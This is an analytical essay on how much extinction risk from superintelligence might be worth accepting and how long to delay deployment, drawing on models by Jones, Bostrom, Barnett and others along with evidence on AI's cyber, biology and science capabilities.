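| 0.09% (Ord, everything except AI) | 0.9% | 31 years | 40 years |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 7.5% (Yudkowsky in 1999) | 43% | none | 2 years |

The last row uses Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate, quoted in the satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 and was in a hurry to build AI first. Spread evenly over 16 years, that risk is about 7.5% a year, and anyone who believed it should have accepted a 43% risk of extinction from AI. No such war happened, which shows how overestimating other dangers can lead someone to accept a very large risk from AI.

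People who think AI is fairly safe don't necessarily have a reason to hurry either. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38%, but they also thought other causes of extinction were very unlikely. Subtracting their figure for AI from their total of 1% leaves a background risk of about 0.008% a year, which gives a threshold of 0.08%. Their estimate of the AI risk is almost five times that. This calculation is rough, because subtracting medians is imprecise and the 0.38% allows for the possibility that nobody builds a dangerous AI this century. Still, the decision depends on how the two risks compare, and people who think the risk from AI is low often think other risks are low too.

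*Superintelligence 27* attributes to Kenzi Amodei an argument for a much higher background risk. Telescopes can detect about 10²² stars, but astronomers have seen no sign that a civilisation from any of them has spread through space. Something must prevent this nearly everywhere, and it might be a disaster that civilisations meet at about our stage. A hostile superintelligence is unlikely to be that disaster, because it would probably spread through space itself and be just as visible. The disaster would then have to be something else, perhaps something nobody has thought of.

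This would be a good reason to hurry if we knew the obstacle lay ahead, but it may be behind us, since life might almost never get started. A reader of the post adds that an AI could destroy its makers and then never spread into space. The known risks also don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation.

### What does the rule leave out?

With a constant background risk, humanity will certainly die out eventually if it never builds superintelligence. Under the rule, deployment is therefore always justified eventually, however dangerous it is. If safety research is nearly useless, deployment is justified immediately. For example, at a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 20% transition risk is worth taking now if it is falling by less than 0.4% of its value each year, because waiting would barely reduce it.

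That conclusion assumes that people can never make the world safe without superintelligence, and defenders of the argument need a reason to think so. Suppose people could do it over the next century through treaties, vaccines and better government, at a total existential risk of 9%. Deploying superintelligence would then be wrong unless the transition risk was below 9%, even if that meant never deploying it.

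Background risk could also rise over time. If cheap laboratory equipment allows engineered plagues to be made much more easily in 2045, today's risk may be well below the average for the century. In that case, people could safely wait for now, but they would want superintelligence ready before 2045.

The model also assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove all other risks. If it removed only half of Ord's background risk, the highest acceptable transition risk would fall from 9% to about 4% when comparing deployment now with no deployment this century. A superintelligence that obeyed several rival governments might not remove even half, since those governments could use it to build weapons against one another.

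Nobody knows how fast research reduces the transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that the risk would have been 50% in 2022 and would fall by one percentage point a year. On that guess, and with Ord's background risk, people should wait about 50 years, until the transition risk is almost gone. Its author calls these estimates very uncertain. Progress might also depend less on time than on whether researchers have advanced systems to study, which is partly why Bostrom's 2026 model often favours a late pause. A delay could also add to the danger. If companies keep improving chips in the meantime, developers may have so much computing power when it ends that AI improves too suddenly for anyone to react.

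Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Assuming a transition risk of 20% today and Ord's background risk, a 14-year wait would be about right if the transition risk fell by 30% a year. If it fell by only 10% a year, the wait should last until about 2057. By this rule, the proposed delay, which many in the industry would consider extreme, is therefore too short unless safety research speeds up a great deal.

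Finally, the rule treats all successful futures as equally good and gives no weight to people who die while they wait. Someone who expects many surviving futures to be nearly worthless would want to wait for more than safety, and someone who cares mainly about people alive today would want to wait less.

### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell make a more general case for faster technological progress in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They accept that new technology can increase the yearly risk of catastrophe, but argue that faster progress usually lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever happens, for two reasons.

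One reason faster progress can reduce existential risk is that people spend less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.5% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is 22%. If progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 25 years, the total risk is 12%. Faster progress would still be safer overall if it raised the yearly risk to 0.8%, but not if it raised it above 1%.

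The other reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. Extra consumption adds less to their lives, so they give up less by spending on protection, and they have a better future to protect. Britain, for example, burned coal in its cities for centuries and passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, when it could afford cleaner fuel. The paper finds that, under fairly broad conditions, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, and that faster growth brings the safe period closer.

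This is a good argument against stopping economic growth in general, but a weaker one for deploying superintelligence. Moving faster can reduce a risk that builds up year by year, because people are exposed to it for less time. The risk from the transition to superintelligence doesn't build up this way. If developers have to get superintelligence right at the first attempt, arriving sooner doesn't make the attempt any safer, and it leaves less time to prepare.

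The argument also holds only if governments react as quickly as technology changes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical decade with a century's worth of discoveries, including penicillin but also the atomic bomb. At that speed, the time from the discovery of nuclear fission to the bombing of Hiroshima would have been about eight months. Governments would then have had a little over two years to negotiate the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which actually took them until 1968. AI might help diplomats work faster, but voters and parliaments would still need time to decide.

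Safety also benefits people who don't pay for it. A country that spends money to prevent a global catastrophe bears the whole cost but gets only a share of the benefit, so even very rich countries can spend too little on prevention.

### Is AI making other risks better or worse?

All these calculations treat background risk as separate from AI, but AI systems far from superintelligent can already change it. The clearest evidence so far is about hacking.

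In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks, the hardest of which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into that network in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

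A real company would be harder to attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But the model's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

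Hacking bears on existential risk because hackers could steal a dangerous AI system or shut down the hospitals and power stations that people need in a crisis, though breaking into a company is far from killing everyone. It also tests the hope that AI will help defenders first. The best AI systems usually belong to companies that can choose who uses them, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its safeguards are easy to remove. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that these models were only about four months behind the best systems, and that the AI Security Institute sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare. The gap was 6 to 10 months in the institute's 2025 tests. The institute cautions that open models may not catch up as quickly with the latest advances.

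On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government first and kept their methods secret. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the flaws didn't affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Both companies plan to move their systems to such encryption by mid-2027.

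This is a good example of AI helping defenders, since the flaws had always existed and a criminal might have found them first. But the defenders were also lucky that a replacement was ready, because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. Even so, replacing old encryption everywhere will probably take years, while finding the flaws took months of testing. New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored to try to read later.

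The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming so far. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

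So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested models from the middle of 2025, and much more capable ones now exist. It didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, who are more likely to succeed at making a weapon. Still, it shows that good answers from a chatbot don't quickly turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. The hacking tests don't offer the same reassurance, because in those the AI does the work itself.

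Defence is also likely to be slower in biology than in computing. A software company can send a security update to a billion devices overnight, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials and then be given to people. If AI speeds up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, the attacker may still gain more, because releasing a virus takes much less time than vaccinating a country.

If today's AI raises background risk, the timing rule favors deploying superintelligence sooner. For example, if the background risk rises from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, the risk threshold for deployment rises from about 1% to about 5%, and the wait falls from 30 years to 14. An AI company could therefore make the world more dangerous and then cite the danger as a reason to hurry. But the same evidence supports controlling the systems that cause the danger. If restrictions on them brought the background risk back to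 0.1%, there would be no reason to accept the higher threshold.

Governments are trying to use these systems for protection too. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and its National Cyber Security Centre, describes testing frontier models in the defence of government networks, partly because simulations reveal only a limited amount about how the models perform in practice. Neither this work nor the search for flaws in encryption needed a superintelligence, so more limited systems may provide some of the protection without the full transition risk.

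## How much risk would the benefits to people alive today justify?

The timing rule for background risk leaves out the 170,000 people who die every day while humanity waits. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay would let about 62 million people die. If it killed everyone, more than eight billion people would die. An economist and a philosopher have each tried to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for benefits on this scale.

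### What is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) first considers only wealth, leaving out medicine. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the US rate over the past 150 years, but each year of using it carries the same small chance of killing everyone. He asks how long people should keep using it.

Jones compares wealth with lives using a standard American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. If the AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, using it for another year costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and gains 10%, so people should keep it running. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, so they should switch it off at once. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and experts' estimates of the risk differ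 by far more than these two figures do.

Even at 1%, people should stop eventually, because they will give up more to stay alive as they get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

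With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

These answers differ so much because any γ above 1 limits how good wealth can make a life. If γ is 2 and death counts as 0, a year of average American life is worth 6 on Jones's figures, and a year with infinite wealth is worth 7. Someone choosing between today's living standards forever and a gamble on infinite wealth should therefore refuse any risk of death above 14%. The economy would grow even without the gamble, so the gamble adds less, and the highest acceptable risk in his fuller model is 7%.

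The risk a person should accept also depends on their income. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about 0.8%. The people who run AI companies are much richer than that, so on this model they should be among the people least willing to take this risk for financial gain.

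### Why do longer lives change the answer?

In Jones's second model, people face the whole risk of extinction once, when they adopt the AI. The AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
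|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists often assume a higher γ. If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but doubling people's lifespans justifies a risk of more than one in four.

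Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling on the benefits of consumption doesn't apply to them. A second century of life can be as good as the first. Jones discounts future well-being at a net 1% a year, and people also die at a rate of 1% a year, so the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present well-being. If AI halves the death rate, the future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. That gain justifies any risk below 25%, even if nobody gets richer.

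So most of the case for accepting a large risk depends on medical advances. On the usual assumptions about γ, someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to extend their lives much should refuse a risk above 7%.

In Jones's model, giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't extend lives, because the loss from extinction counts for more. If AI does extend lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

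That 91% depends on there being no other chance to extend lives. If people could wait 50 years and get the same medicine at a lower risk, later generations would still have it, and a long future would lose very little. Jones says that his model leaves out safety research and that it may be best to delay AI until research can't reduce the risk any further.

### The surgery comparison

Bostrom focuses on longer lives. He prefers to compare deploying advanced AI to surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as Hunt and Yampolskiy do. The patient in his comparison has advanced heart disease and can expect to live only several more months without a bypass operation, but will gain many healthy years if the operation succeeds.

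His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

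(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people already expect.

The general version also allows life to get better. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. Launching is better if

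*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If superintelligence makes life both 35 times as long and twice as good, the limit rises to nearly 99%. If ageing proves too hard to stop and life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60, the limit is 33% if quality of life stays the same and 67% if it doubles.

The formula assumes that failure means a quick death and that success benefits everyone. One commenter on Bostrom's paper points out that an AI might instead leave people in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. Another commenter doubts that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the formula would still allow a risk of up to 77%, even though the other nine would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit.

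### How long should people wait?

People can also launch later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year until the launch, and research cuts the launch risk by a fixed percentage a year. If research reduces the risk at a continuous rate *k*, his equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

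This closely resembles the timing rule for background risk. The main difference is that the yearly danger is now a person's 2.5% chance of dying from any cause, rather than an existential risk of about 0.1%. If research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, people should launch when that risk falls to about 19%. The table gives some of the resulting delays.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
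|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(The 31 years corrects an error in Bostrom's own table, which a commenter found by recalculating it.)

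In the model, the optimal wait is longest when research moves at a moderate pace. It is short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research makes no progress at all, launching is optimal even at a 95% risk, and never launching is optimal only when the risk is above 97%.

These waits are probably too short even for someone who cares only about people alive today. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right life expectancy but too many deaths in the near future, about 560,000 a day, which is more than three times the real number. The real death rate is about 0.8% a year, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and their deaths are decades away. Using that rate in the same rule lowers the launch threshold from 19% to about 6%, and a population that starts with a 20% risk should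 wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. This overcorrects a little, because people alive today would grow older during the wait, but even at a death rate of 1% they should wait nearly nine years.

### Impatience and risk aversion

Few people value the thousandth year of their life as much as the next one. Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years, typically by 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between deploying now and never deploying from 97% to 44%. Anyone who quotes the 97% should add that it assumes people value a year in the 2900s as much as next year.

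He then adds the assumptions that life after superintelligence is twice as good and that people are risk-averse. A risk-averse person might refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. Each column in the next table includes the assumptions of the columns before it.

| Starting risk and yearly cut | No adjustment | 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Risk aversion |
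|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, cut by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, cut by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, cut by 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 80%, cut by 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Bostrom concludes that these adjustments don't overturn the basic result and that delays are mostly modest. That is true when research makes steady progress. But when progress is slow, the discount rate, which nobody can measure precisely, can change the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

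A modest delay can also leave a very large risk. If the risk starts at Irving's estimate of 50% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal launch in the risk-averse version is after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 21%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the optimal launch in that version comes when the chance is still 48%.

### A pause with the finished system

In the model so far, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. The late pause that Bostrom favours comes from a more detailed model, in which this research speeds up once people can build superintelligence and have a real system to study.

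In one of his scenarios, people are five years from the capability and reduce the risk by 5% a year until then. Once they have the system, they can pause before deploying it. During the pause they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. The first 16 months cut the risk nearly in half. Someone who starts with a 20% risk should pause for about 9 months, and someone who starts with 50% should pause for 16. Longer pauses make sense only if the risk starts very high.

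In the model, it is also better to reach the pause sooner. If the person who starts with a 50% risk could skip the five years of preparation, their best choice would be to skip all five and still pause for 16 months. The final risk would be about 26% instead of 20%, but superintelligence would arrive five years sooner. This assumes that researchers would learn just as much from the finished system without the earlier work. If they skipped that work, they might have to spend the pause developing tools they could have built beforehand.

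Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate a pattern, and nobody has measured them. The pattern is the basis of his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which he presents as a possible practical implication. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

His last model adds safety tests. People don't know how dangerous the finished system is, and they consider risks from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, they run a test and then either launch or keep working. In one scenario, a system with a true initial risk of 1% launches after 1.4 years on average, and one with a risk of 99% after 8.9 years. Overall, testing there lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another scenario, testing shortens the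 wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because people launch sooner when a system keeps passing.

Testing helps only a little in all of his scenarios, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Who should be in a hurry?

People differ widely from the average. An American man aged 25 has about a 4% chance of dying before he is 45. If he cared only about himself, he should accept a 20-year delay that cut the launch risk from 20% to 16%. Someone aged 85 would almost certainly die during a 20-year delay, so no reduction in risk could make it worthwhile for them.

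Bostrom adds that the poor and unhappy have more to gain from superintelligence and less to lose. The best launch date is therefore earlier on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the badly off. He considers the objection that someone who has lived 70 years has already had a full life, which would shift priority to the young and favour waiting. He replies that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, though people still want them even then. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

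This is decent evidence that old people want to live, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

### A ten-year pause

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, gives a simpler calculation. He supposes that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and that a ten-year pause would halve that to 1%. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause, a little more than today because the world's population is ageing. Over ten years, that is 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of everyone alive. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save about 82 million lives on average, so the pause would lose about eight times as many lives as it saved. Even if the pause removed the risk completely, it would lose four times as many lives as it saved.

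The result depends heavily on the starting risk. If the risk is 50%, half of the people who die during the pause would have been killed by AI anyway, so the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to about 45%. Barnett's argument is therefore strong against people who think the risk is very small, but weak against Irving.

The answer also depends on how much longer those 680 million people would have lived with AI. If AI could have stopped them ageing, each death during the pause would be as great a loss as a death from extinction. But if AI medicine would have given each of them only five more years, their deaths would mean 3.4 billion years of life lost. The 82 million people saved by the pause would live about 40 more years each, or 3.3 billion in total, so the years lost and gained would be roughly equal.

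A slow rollout doesn't much weaken the argument against pausing. New treatments would have to go through trials and reach poor countries, which might take ten years. A ten-year pause would delay that whole process by ten years, so about as many people would miss the treatments because of the pause as if the rollout were immediate.

### What if future people count?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had counted everyone who might ever live and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should make advanced technology as safe as possible rather than develop it as fast as possible. He held this view even though advanced technology could support so many happy people across the universe that each year of delay loses a vast number of lives worth living.

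His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of that. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains the same amount, so it is worth a delay of at least ten million years. By this reasoning, the pause in Barnett's example would do a million times more good than harm, even though it would lead to eight times as many deaths among people alive today as it would prevent.

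People who care about both present and future generations fall somewhere in between, and even a little concern for the future changes Bostrom's results a great deal. One commenter reran his basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

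*Why I Reject the Longtermist Argument Against Accelerating AI* argues for leaving future people out of the decision because only short-term consequences are reliably predictable. On this view, nobody should impose massive harm on living people for speculative benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full. That is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the distant future. But extinction is a short-term event, and one of its long-term effects is easy to predict, namely that there would be no more people. The claim that a delay would postpone a cure for ageing is also a forecast, and nobody has a record of predicting such cures reliably.

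Barnett suspects that ordinary people care much more about those now alive than about humanity's survival as such. He imagines two futures. In the first, everyone lives for another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which aliens take over the Earth. In the second, everyone dies after two hellish years and new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first.

They probably would, but the example combines extinction with a century of utopia. A commenter on Bostrom's paper cites better evidence, a survey by Schubert and colleagues. When asked in the plainest way, most participants didn't think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors, but most did when asked to assume that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future. So people's answers depend on how good they expect the future to be, which is another reason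 it matters whether anyone can describe that future.

### Is a 97% risk like killing 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter applied this to a case in which 97% of humanity is killed for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The simple model justifies this just as it justifies a 97% risk of killing everyone, though nearly everyone would find the killing horrifying. The commenter adds that the risk to everyone is worse if one cares about future generations, because the survivors of a massacre could have children.

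Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. His later models include other considerations. He also said there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected outcomes are the same. Such a lottery would also be very unequal, since some people would get centuries of life and others nothing.

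The first part of this reply is fair, but the commenter pointed out that the more careful models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%. Few people would kill a third of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. The distinction between killing and allowing progress also does little to answer the objection, since a company that knowingly launches a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone does more than allow progress.

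Jones raises the same problem with his own model. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. He says many people feel these are different, and that accounting for this could lead to more cautious limits.

### Children and shared projects

Several critics reject the surgery comparison because a failed superintelligence would kill the patient's children too. Bostrom answers that grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. He expects these motives to roughly cancel out.

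This covers only love for people who are alive now. A woman may also want her language to survive, her daughter to have children, or someone to finish her life's scientific work. She exists now, so a view that counts only existing people can still count these wishes. The models leave them out because they measure how long and how well people live, not whether people get what they want. When a commenter raised the wish for the world not to end, Bostrom said it belonged in a study of existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

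Häggström makes this a central complaint in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks average people, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would not say 20% or even 1%, but would find the question crazy. He considers it an unacceptable kind of paternalism to take such a risk on the grounds that people are confused about what is good for them. He also criticises the paper for not mentioning consent.

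Häggström is even angrier about how the paper limits its claims. He calls the passage restricting the analysis to existing people a kind of "deniability clause". He expects readers to take away a recommendation to hurry, while Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom says that ethics may be complicated enough to require studying one part at a time, and that he had already studied the impersonal part in earlier papers. He also says that analysing the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it.

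Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold, and this is worthwhile. But the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding "if only existing people count", so a minister who reads only the conclusion could easily miss that condition.

Another commenter argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have accepted huge risks for a small chance of immortality, since they were also going to die. If each of the last ten generations had taken a 20% risk of extinction and failed to become immortal, humanity would have had only an 11% chance of surviving until now. Bostrom could say that superintelligence is the first such attempt with a good chance of working. That may be true, but the argument then depends on a forecast about medicine that he assumes without defending in detail.

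### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for hurrying also assumes that people will keep dying at about today's rate until superintelligence arrives. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would make longer delays worthwhile, even before anyone received the treatment. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a smaller risk of dying than they now face over ten.

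He also models a sudden fall in the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old when people become able to build superintelligence. If they can already build it and face a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. For people who discount the future less, the best pause is about 15 years.

A critic in the comments complains that the paper models the speed of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely ordinary research is to stop ageing. This is a serious gap. Suppose there is a 30% chance that ordinary research will do so within 30 years. Many of the people a delay seems to condemn could then survive it, so the expected loss of life from waiting is lower than the daily death toll suggests.

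Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, and that it would be hard to get expensive treatments to enough people to affect global death rates. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which is one more reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He added that wars and plagues could kill people during the wait even if ageing didn't. But if people could be made safe both individually and collectively, he wrote, it would be better to develop AI much more slowly, even counting only those alive today.

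## Which benefits require superintelligence?

How much people would lose from a ban on superintelligence depends on which benefits only superintelligence can provide. Bostrom thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing. If it can, people could get part of what they want from superintelligence without building it, and a ban would lead to fewer deaths than one would estimate from the daily death toll.

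| Kind of benefit | Examples | What people lose without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Already delivered | Mathematical proofs, time saved in research | Nothing, as long as they keep the systems they have |
| Foreseeable with existing methods | Drugs that AI helps to design, better vaccines | Probably some speed |
| Perhaps only from superintelligence | An early end to ageing, benefits nobody has thought of | Possibly everything, for as long as the ban lasts |

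The argument that unknown benefits don't justify an irreversible risk is strongest when a benefit is unknown and only the riskiest systems could provide it. It has little force against a program that already saves a chemist an hour a day. Many benefits people discuss, such as cures for cancer, fall between these cases, because people know what they want but not how capable an AI must be to provide it.

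### What has AI delivered so far?

The most impressive results are in mathematics and theoretical physics. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The former physicist Matt von Hippel mentions this result in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), but he wanted to see AI do something he knew from experience was hard. He challenged AI companies to do a calculation about colliding particles in a simplified physical theory. Physicists do these calculations one "loop" at a time, and each loop adds precision and a lot of work. Anthropic's Claude reached nine loops within a month.

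Progress in biology has been slower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how general-purpose models designed small proteins by reasoning and writing code. Of the 322 designs tested in a laboratory, 35 (about 11%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The GPT-6 models did much better when they altered proteins that already worked. For example, 70% of their redesigned nanobodies, which are small antibodies, attached to their targets. A protein that attaches to its target can be the starting point for a drug, though most never become one.

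Most scientists use AI for more ordinary work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in Britain and the United States, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. However, people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and many of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI.

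A randomised trial gives better evidence. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave 400 social scientists two free months of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Six months after the trial began, the social scientists had launched 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted more papers to journals or posted more drafts online. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which makes the lack of an increase in papers easier to believe.

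### Why is testing the new bottleneck?

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. AI helps them think of ideas faster than they can test them. The scientists also spend a lot of time checking what AI produces, and report a shift towards safer questions. AI helps much less at the laboratory bench, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

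Steps that AI can't speed up limit how much faster a project can finish. If laboratory work takes half of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes only twice as fast. If laboratory work takes a tenth of the time, the project finishes ten times as fast.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) applies similar reasoning to 207,000 research sessions. In its scenarios, current AI could roughly double output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. Biology and chemistry gain less because they depend on laboratory work. These scenarios are not forecasts, and the trial with social scientists shows that real output can lag far behind them.

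Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But people who sign up for an AI service probably expect more from it than their colleagues do.

### Has AI made anyone healthier?

By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the agency should rule on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI discovery is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Developers dropped one earlier candidate in phase 1 trials, and another failed in phase 2.

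This is weak evidence against AI, since most drugs fail in trials and the trials take roughly two to seven years. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third, so only six or seven in every hundred pass all three. Even a perfect drug that AI designed in 2025 would probably still be in trials now.

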